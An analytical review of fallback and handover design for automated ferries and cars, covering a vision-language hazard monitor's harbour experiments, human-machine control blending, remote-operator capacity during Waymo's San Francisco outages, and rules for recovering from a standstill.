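A large vision-language model takes seconds to answer and needs too much computation to run on every camera image. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), by Sinha and colleagues, therefore uses a fast monitor to check whether the scene differs from what the robot has met before. Only when it does is a slower language model used to determine whether the robot needs one of several prepared recovery actions. The planner allows for the slower model's delay, since a fast-moving vehicle might otherwise hit an obstacle before the answer arrives.

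In the maritime version of the monitor, OpenAI's GPT-4o describes each camera image in one sentence. A second model turns the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares this embedding with those of 1,000 ordinary scenes:

anomaly score = 1 − highest cosine similarity to any ordinary scene.

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The alert threshold is 0.2375. When the software compares each ordinary scene with the rest, 95% of them stay below this threshold.

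Christensen and colleagues tested the monitor on 100 more ordinary images and ten images edited to show anomalies such as a burning dock, ice sheets and floating containers. It flagged all ten edited images and about 4% of the ordinary ones. With so few anomalies, the true detection rate could be as low as 72% (the lower end of a 95% interval, by our calculation).

The false alarms are also a problem. The monitor processes an image every one to two seconds. As an illustration, a 4% false-alarm rate at one image every two seconds would mean 72 false alarms an hour, although they would tend to come in bursts because neighbouring images are alike. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove some of them, but it would add a delay of 2 to 4 seconds and could suppress a real warning. In a simulated drive in *AutoAgent0* (2026), a study of automated driving, one monitor needed three consecutive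 warnings before it could act. Its warning did not last that long, and the car hit a pedestrian.

### From one camera image to sixteen options

After an alert, Semantic Lookout prepares a small set of choices from a single image taken by the forward camera:

1. A neural network marks every pixel as water or not water.
2. The software draws straight paths from the bow to points ahead of the vessel and projects them onto the image.
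3. It discards any path that leaves the water or comes within 40 pixels of something that is not water.
4. It keeps up to 15 of the remaining paths, chosen so that their endpoints are well spread, and numbers them. Option 0 is station-keeping.
5. The vision-language model receives the image with the numbered paths. It returns one number, a confidence value, and three phrases of at most 15 words each on what it sees, why that matters and what to do.

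The model is instructed to prefer station-keeping when it is uncertain. It can only choose among paths that have passed the water test, so it cannot choose a course across a quay. The result is a short manoeuvre that leaves the voyage plan unchanged, as the MASS Code requires.

The water test is a rough check on clearance, because a pixel covers more distance further away. For example, with an assumed focal length of 1,000 pixels, 40 pixels correspond to 2 m at a distance of 50 m but only 0.4 m at 10 m. The test vessel, a 5 m research ferry called milliAmpère, is 2.8 m wide, so its hull extends 1.4 m to either side of the path. A path could therefore pass the test and still make the hull hit a nearby quay. The ferry carries radar and lidar that could measure the distance, but Semantic Lookout used only the camera.

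The software fixes the paths in world coordinates at the moment of the alert. If the ferry drifts 3 m while the model is working, the chosen path still lies over the same water. But other boats may have moved onto the path in the meantime.

If the model times out or returns invalid output, or if no path passes the water test, the ferry holds its position and the software notifies the remote operations centre. In experiments where the software calls the model three times, the ferry also holds its position when no option wins a majority. Otherwise it follows the chosen path at 1 knot, and the operator can override it with the joystick at any time.

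Holding position is a poor default beside the fire that caused the alert, or in wind too strong for the thrusters.

### How well the models understood the scenes

The main test set contains 40 harbour scenes, ten each of diver flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. The flags and the people are real. Christensen and colleagues used an image-editing model to add the fires and warning signs to real photographs, because staging those scenes would have been dangerous or impractical.

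The first experiment compared 21 combinations of models and settings from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model described the hazard, its implications and a suitable response. GPT-5 then compared each answer with a short text written by people and gave it an awareness score from 0 to 1. Recognising the hazard counted for half of the score.

| Scene type | GPT-4.1, 5.7 s per answer | GPT-5 at high effort, 59 s per answer |
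|---|---|---|
| Fire (edited) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Warning sign (edited) | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Person in the water (real) | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Diver flag (real) | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| All scenes | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Waiting ten times as long therefore gained very little on average. The 95% intervals, 0.83 ± 0.06 and 0.87 ± 0.06, overlap by about two-thirds of their width. GPT-5 graded the answers without information about which company's model had written them, but its grades may still favour reasoning similar to its own.

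The models did poorly on diver flags, which the averages don't show. They often mistook the flag for an ordinary buoy or marker, or overlooked it. Some then gave general advice, such as slowing down or keeping clear, which sounds reasonable, so an operator who reads only the advice could not tell whether the model had noticed the hazard.

GPT-4o, which writes the sentences for the fast alert, scored 0.39 on the flags. If its sentence mentions a buoy but not the flag, the scene resembles an ordinary one and the alert may never trigger. The ten anomalies used to test the alert included large, conspicuous objects, so the test provides little evidence about this risk.

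### Did people accept the chosen paths?

In the second experiment, at least 11 people looked at each scene with its numbered options. They marked every option they found acceptable and the one they considered best. An option counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them agreed, and up to three options per scene could count as best.

GPT-5 at low effort did better than any other model. The comparison also included two rules that ignore what the scene means: always hold position, and always take the path furthest to starboard.

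| Method | Acceptable choice (95% interval) | Among the best choices (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 at low effort, majority of three calls | 68% (52–80%) | 48% (33–63%) |
| Keep to starboard | 50% (35–65%) | 13% (5–26%) |
| Station-keeping | 45% (31–60%) | 38% (24–53%) |

The intervals for acceptable choices overlap, but that does not rule out a real difference. All three methods faced the same 40 scenes, so it is better to compare them scene by scene. The published totals allow a partial check. We calculate that, even on the most favourable assumption about which scenes the methods disagreed on, a gap as large as the one between the model and the starboard rule would arise by chance about one time in eleven if both were equally good. The comparison is also biased towards the model, because the researchers picked the best of 21 after seeing the results.

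The number of acceptable choices in each group of ten scenes shows where the advantage came from:

| Scene type | GPT-5 at low effort | Keep to starboard | Station-keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire (edited) | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Warning sign (edited) | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Person in the water (real) | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Diver flag (real) | 6 | 7 | 1 |

The model made 16 acceptable choices on the 20 edited scenes, compared with 6 for the starboard rule, but 11 on the 20 real scenes, where the rule made 14. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that editing may have made the hazards easier to see, but they think the small size and rarity of the real hazards matter more. The case for the model is stronger against station-keeping, which it matched or beat in every group.

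Understanding a scene also did not ensure a good choice of path. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 for awareness, yet only 45% of its choices were acceptable. Its results match those of station-keeping in all four groups, so it probably chose to hold position nearly every time. GPT-5 at high effort took almost a minute per answer, and 55% of its choices were acceptable, a lower share than at low effort. *Vision and Language* (2026), which tests these models on road scenes, also identifies reliably turning a description into a safe action as the hard part.

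The wording of the instructions also affected the results. Neutral instructions raised the share of acceptable choices for GPT-5 at minimal effort from 60% to 68%, while instructions that encouraged movement lowered its share of best choices from 40% to 25%. These differences are another reason not to give much weight to a lead of a few scenes.

A manoeuvre that people find acceptable is not necessarily safe. The raters saw the same single image as the model and could choose only from the same options, all of which meant moving forward or staying in place. In some scenes the best response may have been to back away or radio for help.

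### Moving away from a fire

The third experiment measured distance, which needs no human raters. The researchers marked the position of the fire in each of the ten fire scenes and simulated the ferry moving along the chosen path from rest at 1 knot.

| Method | Mean change in distance after 10 s | After 30 s | After 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 at low effort | −0.3 m | +1.1 m | +3.5 m |
| Station-keeping | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
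| Keep to starboard | −2.6 m | −2.9 m | −2.9 m |
| Keep course | −4.0 m | −4.3 m | −4.3 m |

The ferry first came slightly closer to the fire on average, probably because every available path led forward. After a minute, it was between 0.9 m closer and 19.5 m further away, depending on the scene. The 19.5 m gain accounts for more than half of the average gain, and the mean for the other nine scenes is about 1.7 m (our calculation).

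The model avoided the clear mistake of the two rules that kept moving towards the fire. But a gain of 3.5 m offers little protection from heat or smoke, and the simulation left out wind. The model's advantage over holding position is therefore small in practice, except in the few scenes where a good escape route lay ahead.

### Five runs in the harbour

The fourth experiment tested the whole sequence on the water with a diver flag on a blue buoy. In each of five runs, the researchers raised the alert by hand, GPT-5 at medium effort chose a path, and the ferry began to follow it. A person in the remote operations centre then took over with a joystick and steered to a dock. In one run the model identified the flag, noted that divers might be present and chose a path through the middle of the channel, to the left of the buoy.

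The sequence worked each time, but the model took about 30 seconds to answer. The researchers brought the operators to the controls only after the ferry had started its manoeuvre. The runs therefore show that the parts work together, but not whether the manoeuvre would have started before an operator already at the desk could act.

The same runs were also used to study the operator's display. The five participants imagined that they were responsible for ten ferries and thought aloud as they took over. None had operated a boat remotely before, and three had never driven a boat at all. All reached the dock without a collision, but several could not tell whether the automation was already acting or only suggesting a manoeuvre.

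Their comments led to several recommendations for the display:

- Show continuously whether the person or the automation is in control, and announce every change.
- Mark the hazard in the camera picture, with its distance and bearing, so that the operator need not look back and forth between camera and map.
- Draw the ferry's path and a recommended safe corridor in the same picture.
- Show when the system detected the hazard and whether it is still tracking it.
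- Keep the explanation to a few words, placed next to the hazard.

The display already showed the time since detection, but it was on the map, where participants under pressure tended to miss it. Some ignored the model's explanation because it was too long to read at that moment. This weakens one argument for using a language model, that it can explain its choice to the person taking over, because the explanation helps only if that person can understand it at a glance.

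Five colleagues in one scenario cannot show how common these problems are. Designers can still learn from their difficulties, because experienced operators supervising real ferries would have less time for each alert.

### What the delay costs

In all of these experiments the vessel started from rest. If it keeps its speed while the model works, it covers the following distances before the manoeuvre begins (illustrative):

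| Time for the model's answer | At 1 knot | At 2 knots, the ferry's normal speed | At 5 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 s (GPT-4.1) | 3 m | 6 m | 15 m |
| 16 s (GPT-5, low effort) | 8 m | 17 m | 41 m |
| 30 s (GPT-5, medium effort) | 15 m | 31 m | 77 m |
| 59 s (GPT-5, high effort) | 30 m | 61 m | 152 m |

At 5 knots, a vessel travels about 77 m in 30 seconds, so a delay that long could make the answer useless. In the fire simulation, the paths that kept course ended within about 15 m of the starting point. After 77 m, the vessel would have passed the end of such a path, and perhaps the hazard as well. Fixing the paths in world coordinates does not prevent this.

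The delay also uses up time that the manoeuvre is meant to cover. If a remote operator needs 20 seconds to take control and the model needs 16 to respond, the ferry manoeuvres for only 4 seconds and moves about 2 m at 1 knot. If the model needed 30 seconds, the operator would take control before it responded. A 30-second delay would matter much less on a merchant ship whose captain needs about three minutes to take control, if the ship had room to continue.

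*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that the time a system spends on diagnosis may cause the collision the system is trying to prevent. The remedy is to start a simple response as soon as the alert sounds. The ferry can slow down or hold its position while the model works out whether this is the right place to wait. Christensen and colleagues recommend a model that answers in under 10 seconds and reassesses the scene repeatedly, followed by a slower model when time allows. They have not yet tested this arrangement, because their own system chose a manoeuvre once and did not replan.

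### Newer models and road systems in 2026

All the models in the harbour experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may recognise diver flags much better. The project page of Christensen and colleagues lists their paper as submitted to *Ocean Engineering* and mentions no follow-up study. Other recent maritime work uses language models for different tasks. In *CORALL*, Agyei, Sarhadi and Naeem (2026) apply one to the collision regulations, and *Language-Grounded Semantic Target Navigation for Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (2026) covers steering towards a target that a person has described.

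The closest comparison is *AutoAgent0*, which tests a driving system on simulated roads. The system checks each path that the ordinary driving software proposes. If none passes, a vision-language model picks a manoeuvre from a fixed library, which includes braking, creeping forward, going around an obstacle and reversing. Rule-based software then checks the resulting path. If it rejects the path, the model receives the reason and can try again, with up to three calls in total.

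The researchers tested several versions on routes with unusual hazards, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the model:

| Response when no proposed path passes the check | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Brake | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Pick a manoeuvre at random | 73.0% | 0.210 |
| Model picks a manoeuvre | 77.0% | 0.125 |
| Model picks and revises after a rejection | 83.4% | 0.145 |

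The full system completed more routes than braking but had nearly three times as many collisions. This may be a reasonable trade-off for a robotaxi that has to finish its trip without help. A fallback before human takeover does not have to finish the trip, so braking is the better choice on these figures. A ship that cannot stop in place has no equally simple alternative, so the case for using a model is stronger at sea.

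The collision rate also depended on the model, at 0.125 per route for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 0.145 for Opus 5 and 0.210 for the small Qwen3.5-9B. In one scene with a vehicle blocking the road, both Qwen and Astra at first misjudged the vehicle's motion. Qwen crept forward and swerved, and the run ended with a collision and a timeout. Astra braked and waited, then identified the vehicle as stationary and drove around it. Astra's cautious first action gave it time to correct its mistake, which Semantic Lookout does not allow because it chooses only once.

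The same study adapted AESOP, the fast-and-slow method by Sinha and colleagues, to these roads. Cars using it completed 48.8% of the routes, compared with 63.8% for cars with no monitor. Frequent interventions may have stopped them from making progress. The result comes from a rival team's adaptation and a single run per route, but it shows that a method that works in one setting can be worse than having no monitor in another.

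A model's safety judgements can be badly wrong before calibration. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) used labelled examples to calibrate when two models raise an alarm about a planned path. The calibrated monitors flagged 89.6% and 88.4% of unsafe paths in simulation. The figures imply that the uncalibrated models flagged only about 5% and 39%. Semantic Lookout gets a confidence value from its model but does not use it to decide whether to follow the chosen path. A designer who wants to use such a value should first check how often high confidence goes with a bad choice.

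Waymo, which operates robotaxis, reports a similar division of work on real roads. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes vision-language models as good at reasoning about a scene but too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to drive alone. Waymo uses them to give hints to faster driving software, and a separate layer checks every path. The company published no test results for this arrangement. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo published the post to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut to safe self-driving.

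### Using the model to name the hazard

The harbour results suggest a similar division of work for ships. The models were better at describing hazards than at choosing among 16 numbered options, so a designer could use the model only to identify and locate the hazard, and have ordinary software choose the path. For example, the software could avoid everything within 50 m of a diver flag, just as it avoids shallow water.

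If the ferry had kept to starboard for every diver flag and person in the water, and held its position for every fire and sign, it would have made 27 acceptable choices in the 40 scenes, as many as GPT-5 (illustrative). This rule was chosen with hindsight, and it assumes that something has identified the hazard correctly. Even so, the result suggests that much of the model's value lies in recognising the hazard, which was also the hardest part for the model in the scenes with flags.

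The planner should use the model's answer only to add caution. If the model reports divers, the ferry keeps further away, but if it reports nothing unusual, the ferry still keeps the distance that its other sensors require. A false report then delays the ferry or blocks a usable route, while a missed hazard leaves the ferry no worse off than it would be without the model. The exception is when two hazards call for opposite responses, such as a fire upwind of a ferry with divers behind it. Software can detect that no path satisfies both limits, but a person has to decide which one to relax.

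## Passing control to a driver or remote operator

A person usually has to take over while the vehicle or vessel is still moving, even if the system has chosen its manoeuvre well. The system must recognise that the person intends to take control, transfer control at a suitable rate, and show who is steering during the handover. A remote operator also depends on a radio link and may have other vehicles waiting for attention.

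### What counts as deliberate input

A driver's knee can bump the steering wheel, and a drowsy driver can slump onto it. If any touch switched off the automation, the car could be left with nobody controlling it. If the threshold for switching it off is too high, a driver who has noticed a real danger has to struggle to override it.

Regulation 157 deals with this mainly by requiring a combination of signs. By Karakaya's summary, a driver can end a minimal risk manoeuvre in any of these ways:

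- steering with more than a set force for a set time
- holding the wheel while braking or accelerating
- holding the wheel while the car detects that the driver is attentive, for example looking at the road or the mirrors.

A foot that knocks the brake pedal therefore does not switch off the automation unless a hand is also on the wheel.

During a minimal risk manoeuvre the car also turns the wheel, which makes the driver's steering harder to detect. In his simulator experiments, Karakaya therefore adapted the usual 2-degree threshold, requiring the driver to hold the wheel at least 2 degrees away from the car's steering angle for at least a second. A car at 130 km/h covers 36 m in that second, so a production system that copied this rule would respond late if the driver swerved suddenly. A higher force threshold with a shorter duration might suit a production system better.

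### Sudden or gradual transfer

In a sudden transfer, the automation gives up control as soon as it accepts the driver's input. It is clear who is in control, but the driver has to take over whatever the car was doing. If the automation was steering through a motorway bend and the driver has only a light grip on the wheel, the car can begin to leave its lane in little more than a second.

A gradual transfer temporarily blends the person's commands with the machine's. This avoids a jolt, and an accidental nudge of the controls has little effect. However, the person and the machine may give opposing commands.

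The milliAmpère ferry, which Christensen and colleagues used for their harbour runs, has a gradual override. Its software combines the forces that the automation and the joystick command:

desired = (1 − α) × machine + (0.5 + 0.5α) × human.

The blending factor α is 0 under automatic control and 1 under full manual control. Even at α = 0, half of the joystick command reaches the thrusters. Christensen and colleagues say this guarantees at least 50% human authority.

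That guarantee concerns the command and not what the ferry does. Suppose the automation orders full thrust ahead (+1) and the operator pulls the joystick fully astern (−1). The result is

desired = (1 − α) − (0.5 + 0.5α) = 0.5 − 1.5α.

At α = 0, the ferry still applies half its thrust forward. The two commands cancel at α = 1/3, and the ferry starts to follow the operator's command only after that point. An operator who cautiously pulls the joystick halfway back has to wait until α = 0.6.

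How long this takes depends on how α changes over time, which the paper specifies in Appendix B. While the joystick command exceeds a threshold, α rises at a rate of 1/T, where T is the transition time. The commands in the example therefore cancel after T/3, and the operator has full control after T. The appendix gives no value for T.

The table uses the example of a 20-tonne ferry with 3 kN of thrust in each direction, moving towards a quay at 1 knot. The figures leave out water resistance and are for the worst case, in which the automation keeps ordering full thrust ahead.

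| Transition time T | Commands cancel after | Distance to stop (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sudden transfer) | 0 s | 0.9 m |
| 2 s | 0.7 s | 1.7 m |
| 5 s | 1.7 s | 2.9 m |
| 10 s | 3.3 s | 5.2 m |

With a 10-second transition, the ferry speeds up to about 1.2 knots while the operator pulls full astern, and it needs almost six times the distance to stop that it needs after a sudden transfer. A transition this long would hardly satisfy the MASS Code's provision that a person can take control immediately, but one of about a second might.

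The worst case is less likely when the ferry cruises steadily, because the automation then needs little thrust and half a joystick command outweighs it. But a controller built to hold a speed or position treats the operator's push as a disturbance, like a gust of wind, and increases its own thrust to resist it. Freezing or cancelling the automatic command as soon as the joystick passes its threshold would prevent this.

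Giving the joystick its full weight from the start would also help, because the two full commands would cancel at once. With a 5-second transition, the ferry would stop in 2.0 m instead of 2.9 m. If both commands pushed the same way, however, they could add up to twice the available thrust. On milliAmpère, the software blends the forces before it divides them among the thrusters, so the thrusters' limits apply to the combined command.

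The schedule also returns the ferry to automatic control after the operator lets go of the joystick. Once α reaches 1, it stays there until a time T has passed since the joystick last crossed its threshold, then falls to 0 over another T. Christensen and colleagues want the ferry to return to automatic control if the signal fails during a transfer, but this rule treats a released joystick the same way as a lost signal. If an operator stops the ferry and lets go to study the map, the ferry could start moving again a few seconds later, unless the override has also cancelled the manoeuvre.

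A separate signal confirming that the link works would show whether the link has failed or the operator has let go of the controls. The ferry could then hold position when the operator lets go, and resume its automatic path only after a deliberate command.

### Showing who is in control

During a gradual transfer, the operator and the automation are each partly in control. The same joystick position produces twice as much force at the end of the transfer as at the beginning, while the operator is still learning how the vessel responds. A display could show α as a bar and sound a tone when manual control is complete. Several people in the harbour runs could not tell whether the automation was already acting, so a small icon is probably not enough.

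Drivers face a similar problem. Homans, Radlmayr and Bengler, whose work Karakaya cites, found that people mostly distinguish three degrees of automation: little or none, medium, and high. Levels 2 and 3 fall into the medium group and Level 4 into the high one. A car that performs a minimal risk manoeuvre may be at Level 3 or Level 4, so a driver can easily misjudge whether it still needs help.

In his experiments, Karakaya replaced the takeover request with an announcement of the manoeuvre, because the car could stop without help and a request would have been misleading. A tone sounded, a voice described what the car was about to do, and the instrument panel showed it. The announcement took about 3 seconds, during which the car kept driving automatically.

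### Drivers who intervene during the manoeuvre

Drivers may take over even when told that the car can manage. In Karakaya's earlier simulator experiment, nearly two-thirds of drivers intervened during at least one manoeuvre, and some collided with traffic they had not noticed. He then tested whether better information could make these interventions safer.

Thirty-six people drove in a simulator with a head-up display whose markings appeared to lie on the road ahead. The car was in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway with a hard shoulder when it met an obstacle. The middle lane was free in one scenario and occupied in the other. The basic display marked the obstacle and the car's planned path. An enhanced version, which six interface experts had reviewed beforehand, also recommended what the driver should do.

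About 73% of participants intervened at least once. The enhanced display did not change this share, but it did change how they intervened. With the basic display, 70% chose to pass on the left even when the middle lane was occupied, compared with 21% with the enhanced one. With the enhanced display, more drivers stopped on the shoulder or used it to pass the obstacle, and collisions and other dangerous events were less frequent but still occurred.

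Drivers intervened after about 4 seconds on average, about 2 seconds sooner than in the earlier experiment, even though they had about 3.5 seconds more to respond. Extra time therefore does not necessarily lead to a calmer decision. The information has to reach drivers within the first few seconds, before they start to steer.

Karakaya judged from the videos that some drivers turned their heads towards the mirror and still caused a dangerous event. They may have looked without registering the other car, an error well known to accident researchers, but he had no eye-tracking data to confirm this. If he is right, reminding drivers to check their mirrors would help less than marking the occupied lane in front of them.

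An intervention can be better for other people than the automatic stop. In another experiment, 35 people drove manually near an automated car that stopped on the shoulder, stopped in its lane or swerved left as an intervening driver might. They coped best with the stop on the shoulder and worst with the stop in the lane. This ranking covers only what the surrounding drivers can handle, and the person who swerves may still misjudge the gap.

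Knowing about the automatic stop may also make drivers less ready to take over. Karakaya describes a study by Ichinose and colleagues in which every driver approaching roadworks took over within 10 seconds. Three of the 14 drivers told that their car had a minimal risk function then crashed, compared with one of the 14 who were not told. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Karakaya combines his findings in a "Transition Protocol", a flowchart that the automation follows when it reaches a limit, choosing a manoeuvre based on the situation and the surrounding traffic. Given his results, designers can broadly either aim to stop the vehicle on the shoulder and block the driver's input, or leave the controls free and help the driver use them safely.

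Designers who block the controls have to disconnect both the pedals and the steering wheel completely. In the experiment with a stiff but connected wheel, some drivers forced the car into the next lane while its brake and accelerator no longer responded to them. Full disconnection requires steering without a mechanical link between the wheel and the tyres, which few cars have, so free controls with good guidance are more realistic for most Level 3 cars.

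The protocol depends on the car still being able to detect both the limit and its surroundings. It helps little when sensor failure caused the alert, because the car then cannot reliably indicate to the driver which lane is free.

### When the remote connection fails

If the link fails, a remotely driven car immediately has no driver. A car that receives only remote assistance, such as advice or waypoints, still has working automation, but it may be in a place the automation was not designed for.

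The simplest response is to brake in a straight line, but this can be unsafe when another vehicle is behind. Brettin and colleagues report that their earlier simulation found a high probability of a rear-end collision even when the remotely driven car brakes no harder than a person normally would.

For example, two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, one second apart, and the second driver takes 2.5 seconds to react. If the first car brakes at 4 m/s², the second driver would have to brake harder than any tyre allows to avoid a collision. If the first car brakes at 2 m/s², the second driver needs to brake at only about 3.6 m/s². But the first car then takes 48 m to stop instead of 24 m, and without sensors it cannot detect whether that stretch of road is clear.

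Other researchers have proposed keeping a free corridor ahead of the car, long enough for it to stop if the link fails. As an illustration, a car travelling at 50 km/h that takes one second to recognise the failure and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs 38 m. The corridor protects people in front of the car but not the driver of a vehicle behind it. Ordinary driver assistance, such as lane keeping, is not an adequate fallback either, because it is designed to be used under a person's supervision.

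The car's own automation can't simply serve as the backup either. The car hardly needs a remote operator inside the automation's ODD, and outside it, as in the roadworks example of Brettin and colleagues, the automation isn't designed to bring the car to a safe stop.

Roadworks are a realistic test of this argument. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways in November 2026 because of an "imminent hazard", after what the company called construction-zone encounters on Highway 101.

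Brettin and colleagues require a remotely operated vehicle to be able to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre on its own, and they define a separate operational design domain for teleoperation to apply this rule. They would prefer a dedicated system that only carries out this manoeuvre.

| Who is driving, and where | What happens after a fault or lost link |
|---|---|
| The automation, inside its ODD | The car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre |
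| The automation, outside its ODD without having detected it | Undefined |
| A remote operator, inside the teleoperation ODD | The car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre |
| A remote operator, outside the teleoperation ODD | Undefined |

In the proposal's example, the automation can drive on a dry road with a limit of 80 km/h but not in rain. The remote operator may continue in rain if the fallback system can stop the car safely in rain. If neither system can handle snow, the car must not drive in snow, however good the operator and the network are. The proposal applies to both remote assistance and remote driving.

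This proposal makes approval easier because safety depends on equipment inside the vehicle, so the manufacturer need not prove that the link will never fail. It could hardly prove this even with a second network, since it does not control the mobile phone masts. A weak link still causes more stops, and slowing down when the signal deteriorates remains worthwhile.

The drawback is that a remote operator can no longer take over everywhere the automation fails. The fallback system must detect its surroundings and steer in the same conditions that the automation cannot handle, although stopping is easier than completing a journey. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that such a system amounts to Level 4 automation. They also accept that driving outside the boundary might be justified in an emergency, such as a natural disaster.

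The proposal is a concept with a worked example, and one of its authors works for Vay, a company that operates remotely driven cars. Its central argument is still convincing, because even a skilled operator cannot help once the link is lost. The argument is also consistent with BSI Flex 1886, a British guide that calls for on-board automatic driving capabilities to carry out the manoeuvre and states that a straight-line stop is unlikely to be low-risk in many situations. A German regulation of July 2025 on remotely driven vehicles also requires a minimal risk function but does not specify its design in detail.

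Researchers have often left the communication link between ship and shore out of their safety analyses. Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, cite a review of hazard analyses for automated vessels in which only one method explicitly covered this communication. RBAT, the risk assessment method that the MASS Code refers to, does include the remote operations centre and accounts for the operator's response time and workload.

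### Many alerts at once

Even with a working link, a vehicle may have to wait for a free operator. Suppose 100 vehicles request help at the same moment, 10 operators are on duty, and each request takes 2 minutes. The operators need 20 minutes to handle all the requests. Vehicles wait an average of 9 minutes for an operator, and the last ten wait 18 minutes.

The same team can handle a sustained rate of five requests a minute. If six arrive each minute, the queue grows by one every minute, and after an hour a new request waits about 12 minutes. A team that copes comfortably on an ordinary day can therefore fall far behind after a modest rise in demand.

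This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of the city. *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* (Jacobs) reports that Waymo had more than 800 robotaxis in the Bay Area. Many stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes the company's statement about a power cut in San Francisco. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut caused "a concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, and the slow responses added to the congestion.

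The city's account of the evening comes from text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, which the San Francisco Chronicle obtained. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) gives the details.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells the Chronicle that it is still operating and monitoring the situation |
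| 5:46 p.m. | Lurie reports a car blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire |
| 6 p.m. | Waymo pauses its service |
| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana writes that all reported locations are clear, and says they were clear before 7 |

Lurie sent five messages in three hours, naming places from Chinatown to the Inner Sunset. He apparently did not learn of the pause straight away, and Mawakana apologised for the "disconnect". She told him the cars had pulled over or were heading back to base. Waymo resumed its service the next day.

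The two accounts are compatible. Thousands of successful crossings show that the cars could usually handle a dark signal, but a small share of unanswered requests was enough to block junctions. Stopping to wait for confirmation is cautious for a single car, but it can be dangerous when many cars do it at once where they obstruct others. A car that may have to wait for confirmation should request it before entering the junction, or be able to clear the junction without it.

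Hiring more operators is only a partial solution, because companies are unlikely to keep enough of them on standby for a rare event. For example, if each of 800 cars needs 2 minutes of help every two hours, at least 14 operators are required. If a power cut makes each car ask for help every 10 minutes, at least 160 are required.

Reducing the number of separate requests would be more practical. Since they have a common cause, one operator could approve the four-way-stop rule for a whole district, although a mistaken approval would then affect every car there. Operators should also deal first with the cars in the most harmful positions, so that one blocking a fire engine does not wait behind 50 parked at the kerb.

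This kind of group approval works only for assistance, because someone driving a car or vessel remotely can attend to only one at a time. In a controlled study that Christensen and colleagues cite, operators performed worse when supervising three vessels than supervising one.

After the power cut, California's Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission said they were looking into the incident, Cyprus Mail reported. The Department was also preparing rules requiring remote drivers to meet high standards of safety, accountability and responsiveness. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for federal rules to mandate backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake.

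An earthquake would be harder to handle than the power cut, because it could damage the mobile network while raising the number of requests. Neither a larger team nor group approval would help cars that had lost their connection.

In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The cause was different, but one event again stopped several cars at once.

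### Recovery from standstill

After a car stops, someone still has to decide whether it can move. Kröger and Brettin find that, for private cars, the rules and the main safety standards barely cover this decision.

| Rules | Who checks the vehicle | Who may move it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The automation's self-checks, an operator on board or at a distance, or a combination | Left to the manufacturer's operating manual |
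| Germany | A remote operator, who reviews the manoeuvres that the automation proposes | The automation after approval; the operator may suggest an alternative and, if necessary, switch the automation off |
| Switzerland | A remote operator, in much the same way | The automation after approval; if it cannot move the car, only a person on site |

Under the EU rule, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after these checks confirm that the cause has gone. The wording seems to allow the automated system to confirm this without a human, whereas ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes operation.

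Confirming that the cause of a stop has gone can be difficult. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for a stop, from black ice and software errors to the behaviour of passengers. An operator can see that fog has lifted, but a sensor that has started working again may fail a second time. The list also includes an interrupted radio connection. While the connection is down, the remote operator cannot inspect the car, so someone has to go there or the car has to rely on its self-checks.

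The operator needs reliable data on the vehicle, views of the inside and outside, and enough time to understand the traffic situation. The EU rules require cameras or similar equipment for this if a remote operator is part of the safety concept. Kröger and Brettin expect operators to make mistakes, because the work switches abruptly from monotony to high pressure and one person may be responsible for several vehicles. They think better automation could technically take over much of the task, but that outside help will be indispensable at least while such cars are being introduced.

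The rules are least helpful when the fault remains, because they do not cover how to remove a defective car from the road or what to do about a partial failure. Suppose a car has stopped in a live motorway lane because it lost its backup power supply, but otherwise works normally. The EU rule does not allow it to leave while the cause is still present, yet staying there for half an hour could be far more dangerous than driving 300 m to a lay-by on the remaining supply.

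Kröger and Brettin want operators to compare the risk of staying with the risk of moving, and to consider letting a faulty car drive to a safer place. Manufacturers can state in advance which faults allow such a move, how far and how fast the car may go, and who has to approve it. Otherwise, an operator has to work out these limits for each stranded car while traffic approaches from behind.

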